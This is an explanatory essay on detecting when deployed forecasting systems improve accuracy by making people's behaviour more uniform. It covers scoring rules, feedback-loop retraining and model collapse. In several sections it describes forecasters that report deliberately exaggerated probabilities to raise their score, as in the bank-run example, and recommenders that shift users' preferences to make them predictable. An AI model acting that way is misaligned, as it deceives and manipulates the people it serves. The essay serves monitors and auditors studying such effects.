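# Detecting when a deployed forecasting system makes its environment more uniform

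## How a forecaster can score better by changing what it forecasts

Forecasting systems estimate things such as the price a house will fetch, how long a drive will take or which video a person will watch next. Banks, hospitals, police forces and websites use them on millions of people, who often see the forecasts or are affected by decisions based on them. A forecast can therefore help to cause or prevent what it predicts. One possible result is that people's behaviour becomes more alike and so easier to forecast. The system's accuracy then improves even if it has learned nothing new. Anyone monitoring the system, such as its operator, an auditor or a regulator, needs a way to tell whether accuracy improved for this reason or because the system learned.

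The American property website Zillow illustrates the problem. It publishes an automated estimate of the value of 116 million homes and scores the estimate against the eventual sale price. Zillow (2017) put the median error at 5 percent, down from 14 percent in 2006. Two years later, Zillow (2019) reported an error below 2 percent, though only for homes then on the market. By July 2025, Zillow's accuracy page listed errors of 1.83 percent for listed homes and 7.01 percent for unlisted ones. Some of the improvement plainly came from learning more about houses. The 2019 model began to use photographs and asking prices, and an asking price holds a lot of information about the sale price. But buyers and sellers also look at the estimate. If they move their prices towards it, the error falls even if the model has learned nothing more about houses, and we can't tell from the error figures how much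 of the improvement came that way.

### Error and variance

A predictor is a rule that takes facts about a case, X, and returns a forecast, f(X), of an outcome, Y. A loss is a score for a single forecast, where higher is worse, and training is a search for a predictor with a low average loss. The usual loss for quantities is the squared error, (Y − f(X))², and its average over many cases is the mean squared error. The best forecast from X under this loss is the conditional expectation E[Y|X], the average outcome among cases with the same X.

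Two kinds of spread matter here. Outcome variance, Var(Y), is the average squared distance of outcomes from their own mean, and it is the same number however much or little the forecaster knows. Residual variance is the spread of outcomes around the forecast. For a forecaster with no systematic bias it equals the mean squared error. A standard identity connects them:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

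Var(E[Y|X]) measures how much the average outcome differs between kinds of case, which is the part of the spread in Y that X explains. E[Var(Y|X)] is the average spread left among cases that look identical to the forecaster. The mean squared error of a forecast f(X) is E[Var(Y|X)] plus the average squared gap between f(X) and E[Y|X], so a forecaster that uses everything X contains has an error of exactly E[Var(Y|X)]. A forecaster learns by closing that gap or by adding facts to X so that X explains more of the spread, and neither changes Var(Y).

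Suppose a video service forecasts how many minutes each user will watch tomorrow. Outcome variance is 100 (a standard deviation of ten minutes) and the model explains 40 of it, so its error is 60. If the engineers add data on weekday habits and the model then explains 55, the error drops to 45 while outcome variance stays at 100. If instead the engineers do nothing, but users start watching whatever the service has queued up, the variance that the model could not explain might shrink by 15. Outcome variance would then fall to 85, the model would still explain 40, and the error would also be 45.

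| | Outcome variance | Explained | Mean squared error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Model learns | 100 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Unforeseen variation shrinks | 85 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| All variation shrinks in proportion | 75 | 30 | 45 | 40% |

Error does not distinguish the last three rows. The share of variance explained (R²) is of limited help because it also rises in the third row, where the model has learned nothing.

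American inflation is a real example of forecast error falling because the thing being forecast became less volatile. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, took a simple model that forecasts inflation from its own past and computed the forecasts it would have made at each date from the data up to that date. Its typical error over a four-quarter horizon fell from 1.89 percentage points in 1970–1983 to 0.62 in 1984–2004, a reduction of almost nine tenths in squared terms. Over the same period, models that also used economic activity lost their advantage. The mean squared error of the model that added unemployment went from 12 percent below the simple model's to 48 percent above it. Forecasters had become less able to improve on a naive guess, even though errors were smaller. Stock and Watson ran these forecasts in retrospect, so the forecasts cannot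 have made inflation less volatile.

### Forecasts that move their outcomes

Most deployed systems offer no such guarantee. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced its title term for settings where publishing or using a forecast changes the distribution of outcomes. Its opening example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to a loan applicant it judges likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. A forecast can also be self-defeating. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation app tells everyone leaving a concert which road is fastest, everyone takes it, and it is no longer the fastest.

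*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast can still exist. Publishing a forecast ŷ leads to an outcome R(ŷ), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast at least once. A forecast where they meet is called a fixed point, meaning that it comes true once its own effect is counted.

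A forecaster that influences outcomes can reach a fixed point with a lower error than it could have achieved without that influence, even if outcome variance doesn't fall. The following example adapts, with round numbers, the biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use to illustrate their framework. An event happens to 70 percent of people in one group and 30 percent in another group of equal size. The best forecasts are 0.7 and 0.3, with a mean squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Now suppose forecasting shifts each group's true rate from its original value, away from one half, by a fifth of the forecast's distance from one half. The fixed point is 0.75 and 0.25, because 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the error there is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Half of all people still experience the event, so outcome variance stays at 0.25, but each group is more uniform internally and the two groups' rates are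 further apart. A monitor who saw error fall while outcome variance held steady would be wrong to conclude that the model had learned something.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, measured such a pull in house prices. They used Zillow's updates to its algorithm to estimate how far sale prices follow the displayed estimate, and found an average reliance of 15 percent, so an extra $10,000 on the estimate adds about $1,500 to the expected price. If a house that would have sold for $400,000 has a displayed estimate of $410,000, it sells for $401,500, and the recorded error is $8,500 instead of $10,000. If every sale behaves this way, the mean squared error falls by about 28 percent with no change to the model. The video example needs a smaller pull of about 13 percent. Provided the forecasts already make full use of the information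 available to the model, moving each outcome that far towards its forecast reduces the mean squared error from 60 to 45 and the outcome variance from 100 to 85.

When the estimates contain errors, the same pull can spread prices out instead of drawing them together. At the extreme equilibrium of Malik and Manzoor's model, buyers and sellers rely completely on the estimate. The sale price always matches it, so the measured error is zero, but neither is related to what the home would be worth to people who had never seen an estimate. Market evidence suggests that real markets are far from this extreme. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, followed homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh through three algorithm updates in 2019. A 1 percent higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.733 percent and, at a given asking price, raised the sale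 price by 0.081 percent. Because each effect is smaller than the change that caused it, a disturbance shrinks at every stage, and in their simulations it soon disappears. Local price gaps that opened when the pandemic emergency began in March 2020 also closed within months. However, the asking-price result means that some of the information the 2019 model gained from asking prices came from Zillow's own earlier estimates.

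### Whose doing the change is

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the distribution of a system's inputs or outcomes that the system's own behaviour caused. Performative prediction refers to the setting in which such changes occur. The shift can include changes in who uses the system. A news site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and if the remaining readers are easier to predict, the site's predictions become more accurate even though no individual reader has changed.

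*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses the contrasting term "intrinsic drift" for change in the data that comes from any source other than the model. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the medical example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital uses a model.

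A shift that the system caused may be what its owners want. Krueger and colleagues describe an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash never happens. Such an alarm also lowers outcome variance. If collisions in some dangerous situation fall from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, the variance roughly halves, from 0.0196 to 0.0099. Hospitals forecast readmissions to prevent them, and Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, discuss job centres that forecast long-term unemployment so they can offer training to those most at risk. These forecasts are meant to reduce variety in outcomes. So even after a monitor establishes that a system has made its environment more uniform, someone still has to judge whether the lost variety was worth keeping before calling the change a fault.

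### Three questions for a monitor

When a deployed system's error falls, a monitor needs to find out whether variance has also fallen, whether the system caused that drop in variance, and whether the system's training selects for causing it. Training selects for it if a version of the model that makes its future data easier is more likely to survive for that reason. Each question needs different evidence, and a yes to one does not answer the next.

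Whether variance has fallen depends on which group is measured. Rodemann and colleagues analyse a company that tests a routing model on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In their worst case, the model's predictions are misleadingly self-fulfilling in the sample but self-negating in the wider population. A fall in variance among existing users is therefore weak evidence about everyone else.

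Even if variance has fallen everywhere, the cause may be unclear, as it is for the fall in inflation's variance after 1984. Stock and Watson write that the obvious explanation is a shift in monetary policy from a reactive to a forward-looking stance, but they list several others, including changes in the structure of the economy and deeper financial markets, and do not choose among them. If the monetary explanation is right, the forecasts that central bankers acted on helped to calm inflation, but under the other explanations forecasting may have had no part in it. Standard drift-detection software can signal that the data have changed, but as Gower-Winter and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish a change that the model induced from one that would have happened anyway. Total variance may also stay the same if outside events widen the spread of outcomes while the system narrows it,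 so the lack of a fall in variance does not rule out an effect from the system.

Even proof that the system caused the fall would not establish that its training rewarded the fall. A collision alarm fitted once on archived recordings reduces crashes, but its training did not reward the reduction, because its warnings could not change the recordings. Ordinary retraining can have a similar result without any preference for easy data. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes a model in which predictions mix with the data for the next round of fitting. When people follow the predictions closely, errors in this model can shrink towards zero.

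Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does adopt it. A recommender that scores better once hard-to-predict users leave has an incentive to drive them away. That incentive stays hidden rather than revealed if the training method never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's audience. It can also be revealed but not pursued, perhaps because the model is too small or has seen too little data to learn which recommendations drive people off. A monitor would then find no effect on variance, but might find one after an upgrade that nobody thought of as a change to the system's aims.

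## Why accuracy scores reward a more predictable world

Even proper scoring rules reward a forecaster for making outcomes more certain when forecasts can influence those outcomes. These scores are designed so that forecasters do best by stating their honest beliefs, and they work as intended only if the forecasts have no effect on what happens.

### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p for an event whose true probability is q. A scoring rule awards points after the outcome, with more points for better forecasts, and S(p, q) is the average award for reporting p when the truth is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p, so that no report beats the truth on average, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give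 two standard examples. The logarithmic rule awards the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With its sign reversed, it is the loss that developers use to train language models. The quadratic rule awards twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, with Y equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, this comes to 1 − 2(Y − p)², which is the squared error turned upside down and rescaled. Its average is

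S(p, q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, which vanishes when p = q. The middle term is twice the variance of the event, which a forecaster without influence cannot change. An honest forecaster therefore earns G(q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 1 for a certain event and 0.5 for a coin toss. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecaster earns G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), the negative of the event's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. This score is 0 for a certain event and −0.69 for a coin toss.

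Both of these curves are convex (they sag in the middle), as is the curve for every strictly proper rule. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in q, because it weights two fixed scores by q and 1 − q. An honest forecaster's expected score at each value of q is the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. A convex curve is highest at one of its ends, so under any proper rule the best expected score comes from correctly forecasting a certain outcome. A weather forecaster in a desert will outscore an equally skilled one in a changeable climate, which does no harm because neither can alter the weather.

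### Forecasting a bank run

In the main example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This function has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The quadratic score is 0.82 at 10 and 90 percent, and 0.52 at 60 percent. A forecaster who wants a high score and sticks to fixed points will therefore avoid 60 percent, but has no reason to choose the safe bank over the failing one.

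The tie disappears once the forecaster is allowed to report something other than a fixed point. The last two rows of this table, calculated from the same function, show the best available report on each side.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The highest-scoring forecast of all is that the bank will certainly fail. It is slightly false, and it makes a run almost inevitable.

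Exaggeration can improve the expected quadratic score because the score penalises both the variance of the outcome and the mismatch between the forecast and the actual chance. Raising the forecast from 90 to 91 percent raises the actual chance to about 90.6 percent. The mismatch penalty depends on the square of the gap, so it takes away less than 0.0001 points, while the drop in variance adds about 0.01. At almost any fixed point, a small exaggeration loses much less from the mismatch than it gains from the lower variance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. If f, the function from forecasts to actual chances, is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 100 percent maximises the score. The best-scoring forecast can therefore differ from the fixed point even where there is only one and people respond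 only weakly to forecasts.

They also bound how false the best report can be. For two outcomes the bound is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

Here f′ measures how strongly the event responds to the forecast, G′ how much the score gains from extra certainty, and G″ how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. Under the quadratic rule, the right-hand side equals |f′(p)| × |p − ½|. If each extra point on the forecast adds 0.2 points to the event's probability, the best report can be off by at most 10 percentage points under the quadratic rule and about 4.5 under the logarithmic rule. When the researchers generated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and linear responses, the best quadratic-rule report was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, so sizeable errors were common, at least in this toy setting.

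When there are only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but it penalises a mistake near one probability exponentially more than the same mistake near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even the special rule gives the forecaster a reason to favour an extreme fixed point over an intermediate one.

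Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no events and also considered audits. In one of Chan's models, the event's probability starts at p and moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. An honest forecast of p leaves the probability at p, yet no strictly proper scoring rule makes it the best report unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. For example, if p is 70 percent and α is 0.2, the best report under the quadratic rule is 76.7 percent, which raises the actual probability to 71.3 percent. If an auditor catches a misreport with a probability equal to the squared gap between the report and p, and imposes a penalty of 1 (the largest possible squared error), the best report falls to 72.5 percent. A penalty of 10 lowers it to 70.4 percent, but no finite penalty brings it to 70. The bias reverses in Chan's second model, where a confident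 forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. The best report is then less extreme than the truth, because a cautious forecast keeps the event predictable.

Chan proposes to stop scoring accuracy. The expert is paid the same amount whatever happens and faces the audit. The expert can then affect only the expected penalty, which honesty minimises. This could suit a salaried economist, but Chan concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The audit also requires someone to judge how far a report was from the true probability, and an auditor who knew that probability would have little need for the forecast.

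### Learning and steering

Machine-learning engineers usually minimise a loss instead of maximising a score, and their forecaster is a model with adjustable parameters, θ. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once people are living with that model. Perdomo and colleagues define the model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

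The parameters appear twice, once because they determine the forecasts and once because they affect the data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separated the two roles. Let φ be the model now in use. Adding and subtracting the new model's loss on today's data gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A model can lower the first term by fitting present conditions better, which is learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the change in the data. A model that makes this term negative has benefited from steering. The equation is true by construction, so it is not evidence of how any real system behaves.

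Two kinds of model could count as best here. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so refitting it to those data changes nothing. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, where each candidate is scored on the data it would produce. In the biased-coin example from the previous section, where forecasts pushed two groups' rates further from one half, the stable model forecasts the fixed point of 75 and 25 percent. Under Perdomo and colleagues' formula, the optimal forecasts are 83.3 and 16.7 percent.

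| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the two groups | 75%, 25% | 83.3%, 16.7% |
| True rates after deployment | 75%, 25% | 76.7%, 23.3% |
| Loss on the stable model's data | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Loss on its own data | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

Going from the stable model to the optimal one worsens the fit to current data by 0.0069. But steering reduces the error by 0.0111, because the variance within each group drops from 0.1875 to 0.1789. The optimal model therefore has the lower error, even though its forecasts are off by almost seven percentage points.

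Ordinary retraining doesn't select for this gain, because it compares all candidate models on the same data, which the previous model produced. The comparison therefore ignores each candidate's effect on future data. In the coin example, an engineer who begins with forecasts of 70 and 30 percent sees rates of 74 and 26, refits, sees 74.8 and 25.2, and ends up at the stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data there never contradict the model even if a different model would do better. A search for the optimum instead scores each candidate on the data that the candidate itself produces. If a candidate makes people easier to forecast, this improves its score, so the search favours such candidates even if nobody intends to make people more predictable.

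The same thing happens if forecasts are self-defeating. If forecasts in the coin example instead pull the rates towards one half, the stable forecasts are 66.7 and 33.3 percent and the optimal ones are 64.3 and 35.7 percent. The optimal model understates the difference between the groups, which keeps their true rates further apart than the stable forecasts would, at 67.1 and 32.9 percent.

The distinction between learning and steering is less clear in a real company. Hardt and colleagues count A/B tests, in which a firm gives different versions of a system to randomly chosen users, among the ways of searching for the optimum. A company may train every candidate on archived data and then release whichever has the lowest error in live use. Although the training involves only learning, this selection can reward steering, at least when the effects show up among the test users before the test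 ends. A monitor therefore has to look at how the company chooses between models, as well as how it trains them, to find out whether anything in a system's development favours data that is easier to predict.

A stable model can still be harmful. In the coin example, it leaves each group more uniform than it would have been without forecasts. In the bank example, a forecaster who keeps updating to the latest observed frequency will settle at 10 percent if the first forecast is below 60 percent, and at 90 percent if it is above. The starting forecast, not the score, determines whether the bank survives. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this approach safer than optimising over the whole loop, because the forecasts are at least honest and nothing selects the fixed point for its low entropy.

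### How much a firm can gain by steering

A forecaster that cannot move anyone has nothing to gain from the second term. Hardt and colleagues turned this into a measurable quantity, performative power. Take everyone who uses a firm's service and imagine that the firm changes its algorithm. For each person, measure the expected distance between their data as things stand and their data after the change, then average over everyone. Performative power, P, is the largest average that any change open to the firm could produce. If L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance in the data, then

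PR(model fitted to existing data) ≤ PR(optimal model) + 4LP

L is 2 for squared error when forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and only the outcomes respond. A firm that could move the average outcome by at most 0.001 could therefore cut its mean squared error by at most 0.008 through steering. The bound is often far too loose for a monitor to estimate how much a powerful firm actually gains, but a monitor can use it to rule out steering when a firm's power is close to zero.

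Competition can also limit a firm's influence. In a simplified market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power and that the ability to personalise increases it. When two firms offer interchangeable services, performative power falls to zero. In a second model, equal-sized firms share a population and each accounts for its own influence. As the number of firms grows, each firm's influence becomes negligible and the market approaches a stable point. If the firms colluded, they would choose the same optimal point as a monopoly.

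Some evidence suggests that large platforms have a lot of performative power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment with a browser extension, in which consistently moving the top search result down changed the traffic to it by as much as 66 percent. Using assumed but plausible figures for how visitors reach a price-comparison site, they calculate that Google could influence about 30 percent of the site's traffic. However, performative power measures how far people move, regardless of direction, so these results don't show that platforms can make people's clicks easier to forecast.

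### Do recommenders profit from predictable users?

The best-known version of the worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that for a social media algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the algorithm shows, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find items that the user already likes. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and that the consequences include a resurgence of fascism. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length. Computing's *Social media* reports that Russell repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures.

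*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) cites the law professor Frank Pasquale on a Facebook service that forecasts customer loyalty for advertisers. Pasquale said that Facebook has a financial interest in making its forecasts come true.

The argument assumes that the system scores higher when its users are more predictable, that the system can make them more predictable, and that training leads it to do so.

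For systems scored on accuracy, the convexity of proper scoring rules establishes the first premise. Shmueli and Tafti work out where the reward comes from when a platform forecasts behaviour and then nudges people towards the forecast. Their expression for the expected squared error is

noise after the nudge + (average effect of the nudge + bias)² + variance of the fitted model

Bias here means the true average, before any nudge, minus the model's average forecast. Suppose a video service overforecasts a group's average viewing by three minutes, so the bias is −3 and adds 9 to the squared error. Getting the group to watch three more minutes removes that 9. Any average increase of less than six minutes lowers the error, provided it doesn't add noise, and a larger one raises it. A nudge that makes people within the group more alike also lowers the noise. The remaining term depends on how much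 training data the engineers had, and nudging doesn't reduce it.

Shmueli and Tafti imagine a ride-hailing platform that wants to sell driver-risk scores to an insurer. Before the insurer checks the scores, the platform sends more notifications to the drivers it expects to use their phones at the wheel, which makes the forecasts come true. An insurer that bought the scores would find them less accurate for drivers the platform had left alone. Shmueli and Tafti describe what a platform could do, and offer no evidence that any platform has done it.

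Russell's example concerns clicks, which don't measure accuracy. Suppose one user clicks on half of everything, and another clicks on 90 percent of political items and 10 percent of the rest. The second user is easier to predict and can also be made to click more, since a recommender that shows only politics gets 90 clicks per hundred items instead of 50. But a third user who never clicks is more predictable than either, and would give a forecaster a perfect accuracy score while giving a recommender no clicks. So a click-through objective rewards predictability only when the predictable response is a click. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2022) makes the more careful claim that a system trained to maximise results over a long horizon has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they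 are easier to satisfy.

The evidence only partly supports the second premise. The search experiment shows that a platform can change what people click on, but Russell's claim is about what they want. In the forum post's example, showing someone a YouTube channel they had never heard of may make their next ten clicks easy to guess without changing their tastes at all. Either effect would lower the forecast error, so the difference matters less for monitoring accuracy than for Russell's claim, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether the change did harm.

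The third premise is the weakest part of the argument, and scoring rules cannot establish it. Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind as any rational entity would, but this assumes what the premise has to show. When engineers repeatedly refit a recommender to logged clicks, it moves toward a stable point, and its training does not reward it for changing its users. Another objection in the forum post is that changing people is hard, so any gain from it might be lost among random noise and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like. This is a reasonable doubt about the strength of the training signal, but it weakens as systems get better at long-term planning. A reply to the post points out that Facebook had tested reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, to decide which notifications to send. Facebook's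 version can take later rewards into account, whereas a simpler method would have considered only the immediate response. Such a system could in principle learn to give up a click today to make a user click more reliably next month, but only experiments on learning algorithms can show whether one does.

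## How retraining narrows the data without anyone intending it

Many companies refit their forecasting models at regular intervals on recent records. People see the new forecasts, some partly follow them, and their behaviour goes into the records for the next fit. Wherever people have moved towards the forecasts, the new records lie closer to the model than the old ones did, so the next version has a smaller error. The engineers are only trying to fit the latest records as well as they can, and nobody is looking for data that are easier to predict.

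### How quickly the error shrinks

Suppose each person's outcome moves a fraction a of the way towards its forecast in every round. A gap of e between outcome and forecast then becomes (1 − a)e. The residual variance V therefore shrinks by the square of that factor:

V(next round) = (1 − a)² × V(this round)

With a = 0.2, each round leaves 64 percent of the previous variance, so about 11 percent remains after five rounds (0.64⁵). Refitting the model doesn't stop the decline. If the model forecasts the average for a group of similar people, moving everyone the same fraction towards that average doesn't change it, so the refitted model makes the same forecasts. The model is performatively stable from the start, even though its error keeps falling.

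The video service from the first section began with an outcome variance of 100, of which its model explained 40. After five such rounds, the unexplained variance had fallen from 60 to 6.4, reducing the total to 46.4. The share explained therefore rose from 40 to 86 percent with no change to the model.

People also change for reasons unrelated to the system. If each round adds an independent disturbance with variance s², the recursion becomes

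V(next round) = (1 − a)² × V(this round) + s²

The variance now stops falling at s² / (1 − (1 − a)²), where the noise adds as much variance as the pull removes. For a = 0.2, this is about 2.8 times s².

| Round | Residual variance, no fresh noise | Residual variance, fresh noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 38.4 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 36.2 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 31.2 |
| Long run | 0 | 27.8 |

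If a service's residual variance started at 20 with the same noise, it would rise towards 27.8, even though the forecasts were making people's behaviour more alike the whole time.

The shrinkage compounds only if people begin each round where the last one left them. If viewers made up their minds afresh every evening and the forecast then moved them a fifth of the way toward its prediction, the variance would fall once, from 60 to 38.4, and stay there however often the engineers retrained. Habits make the feedback loop much stronger, and so do training sets that retain old forecasts.

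### When errors vanish and when they spread

The model of Veprikov and colleagues, which the first section mentioned briefly, covers a much wider class of loops. It describes the data in round t by a density f_t, a curve showing how common each value is, and writes the loop as

f_{t+1} = D_t(f_t)

The map D_t stands for everything that happens between one round's data and the next, including the sampling of training records, the fitting, the forecasts and people's response to them. It may be random and may change over time. To study accuracy, Veprikov and colleagues apply the map to the residuals, the gaps between outcomes and forecasts.

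For a single outcome, their main theorem supposes that there is a fixed curve g with a finite area under it, and a sequence of positive numbers ψ_t, such that in every round

f_t(x) ≤ ψ_t × |g(ψ_t x)|

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the density. As ψ_t grows, the bound gets taller and narrower around zero while the area under it stays the same. The residuals collapse to a single point at zero if ψ_t grows without limit. If ψ_t shrinks to zero, the bound flattens and the residuals spread without limit, like a normal distribution whose variance goes to infinity. The noiseless recursion above is a special case with ψ_t = (1/(1 − a))^t, which is 1.25^t when a = 0.2.

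The theorem assumes the squeezing. It describes where the residuals end up once someone has found a suitable ψ_t, but we can't use it to predict from a service's design whether the service's errors will shrink or grow. Veprikov and colleagues leave the construction of g to later work.

Their simulations come closer to answering that question by varying two settings. Usage, p, is the probability that a forecast influences a new record. Adherence, s, sets how far people scatter around a forecast they use. The simulations draw each of these new outcomes from a normal distribution centred on the forecast, with a variance of s times the model's current squared error. Despite the name, a smaller s means people follow the forecast more closely, and at s = 0 they do exactly what the model forecast.

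In one design, the researchers began with 2,000 artificial records and fitted a linear model to a window of 600 records. At each step they drew a new record, replaced its outcome, with probability p, with one influenced by the forecast, and dropped the oldest record from the window. They refitted the model periodically until the unused records ran out after 1,400 steps. With p = 1 and s = 0, the residuals collapsed towards zero. With p = 1 and s = 3, they spread out, and with p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, they hardly changed.

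A rough calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the model's forecasts stay fixed and V₀ is the variance in the untouched data. Each refreshed window then has a variance of about (1 − p)V₀ + psV, which settles at (1 − p)V₀/(1 − ps) as long as ps is below 1. For p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, that is 99 percent of V₀. Under this approximation, the residuals cannot vanish while a steady share of new records comes from people the forecasts never reached, because those records keep the variance above a minimum, as fresh noise does in the recursion.

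Veprikov and colleagues track the density of residuals at zero, which estimates ψ_t, and the share of residuals within a narrow band around zero. In a collapse, the density grows without limit and the share approaches 1. When errors spread, both fall towards zero. A company could calculate either one from its logs but, as with the error, couldn't use it to tell learning from a narrowing of the data. The share can also mislead on its own, because it would approach zero if the residuals concentrated outside the band.

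The experiments used two synthetic data sets and three versions of linear regression. Usage and adherence stayed constant during each run, but real users might trust a system more as it improves, or follow it only when the forecast suits them. The simulated loop also changed only outcomes, not the mix of cases in the data. Fybish and Susnjak describe a sampling loop in which decisions shrink some groups' share of the data each round, and in extreme cases those groups disappear. Something similar can happen to unusual words and phrases when language models are trained on each other's output.

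### Language models trained on model-written text

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next words and choosing one. People may publish the resulting text, and a developer may later collect it to train another model. Rare text disappears first because every collection is finite. A phrase expected to appear once on average in a sample has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all, while for a phrase expected to appear ten times the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If the next model learns only from that sample, it may never produce the missing phrase, and then no later model can recover it from its predecessors' output.

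Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They also proved that if you repeatedly fit a normal distribution to a sample and draw a new sample of the same size from the fitted curve, the variance goes to zero with probability one, even though each estimate of it is unbiased. The data narrow without any pull towards a forecast because random errors multiply from round to round. For example, a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends up at 75 percent of where it began.

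In one language experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small model from Meta on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from the training set, and trained the next generation on those continuations. Performance on real text got worse over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, which made the output more uniform, but they also produced some strange sequences that the first model would never have generated.

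Searching for high-probability text to generate the continuations probably contributed to the narrowing, but sampling words according to the model's probabilities doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared output from the open model OLMo with its training data. In the training data, 71 percent of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 57 percent in its output when the model sampled words according to its probabilities and 32 percent when it always chose the most likely word.

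Much of the alarm about collapse came from experiments in which each generation's data replaced everything before it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that this is unrealistic because older data isn't deleted after a model is trained. They found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers, and the same results can count as collapse under some definitions but not others. When synthetic text accumulates alongside older data, the average error on real text no longer grows without limit. In the simplest sampling model, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, which for the world's public text means trillions of generations. Rare text disappears much sooner, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of it to be lost, though they can't say how much.

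### Keeping human text in the mix

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed a loop in which fresh real data make up a share α of each round's additions and nothing is thrown away. Under their assumptions, after t rounds the distance between the model's distribution and the real one is at most proportional to

t^(−min(r, α))

where r describes how fast the method would learn from purely real data. Any positive α is therefore enough for the model to approach the real distribution in the end. The guarantee can be very weak, however. If α is 0.1 and is the smaller of the two numbers, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The theory also doesn't directly cover the logarithmic loss that developers normally use to train language models.

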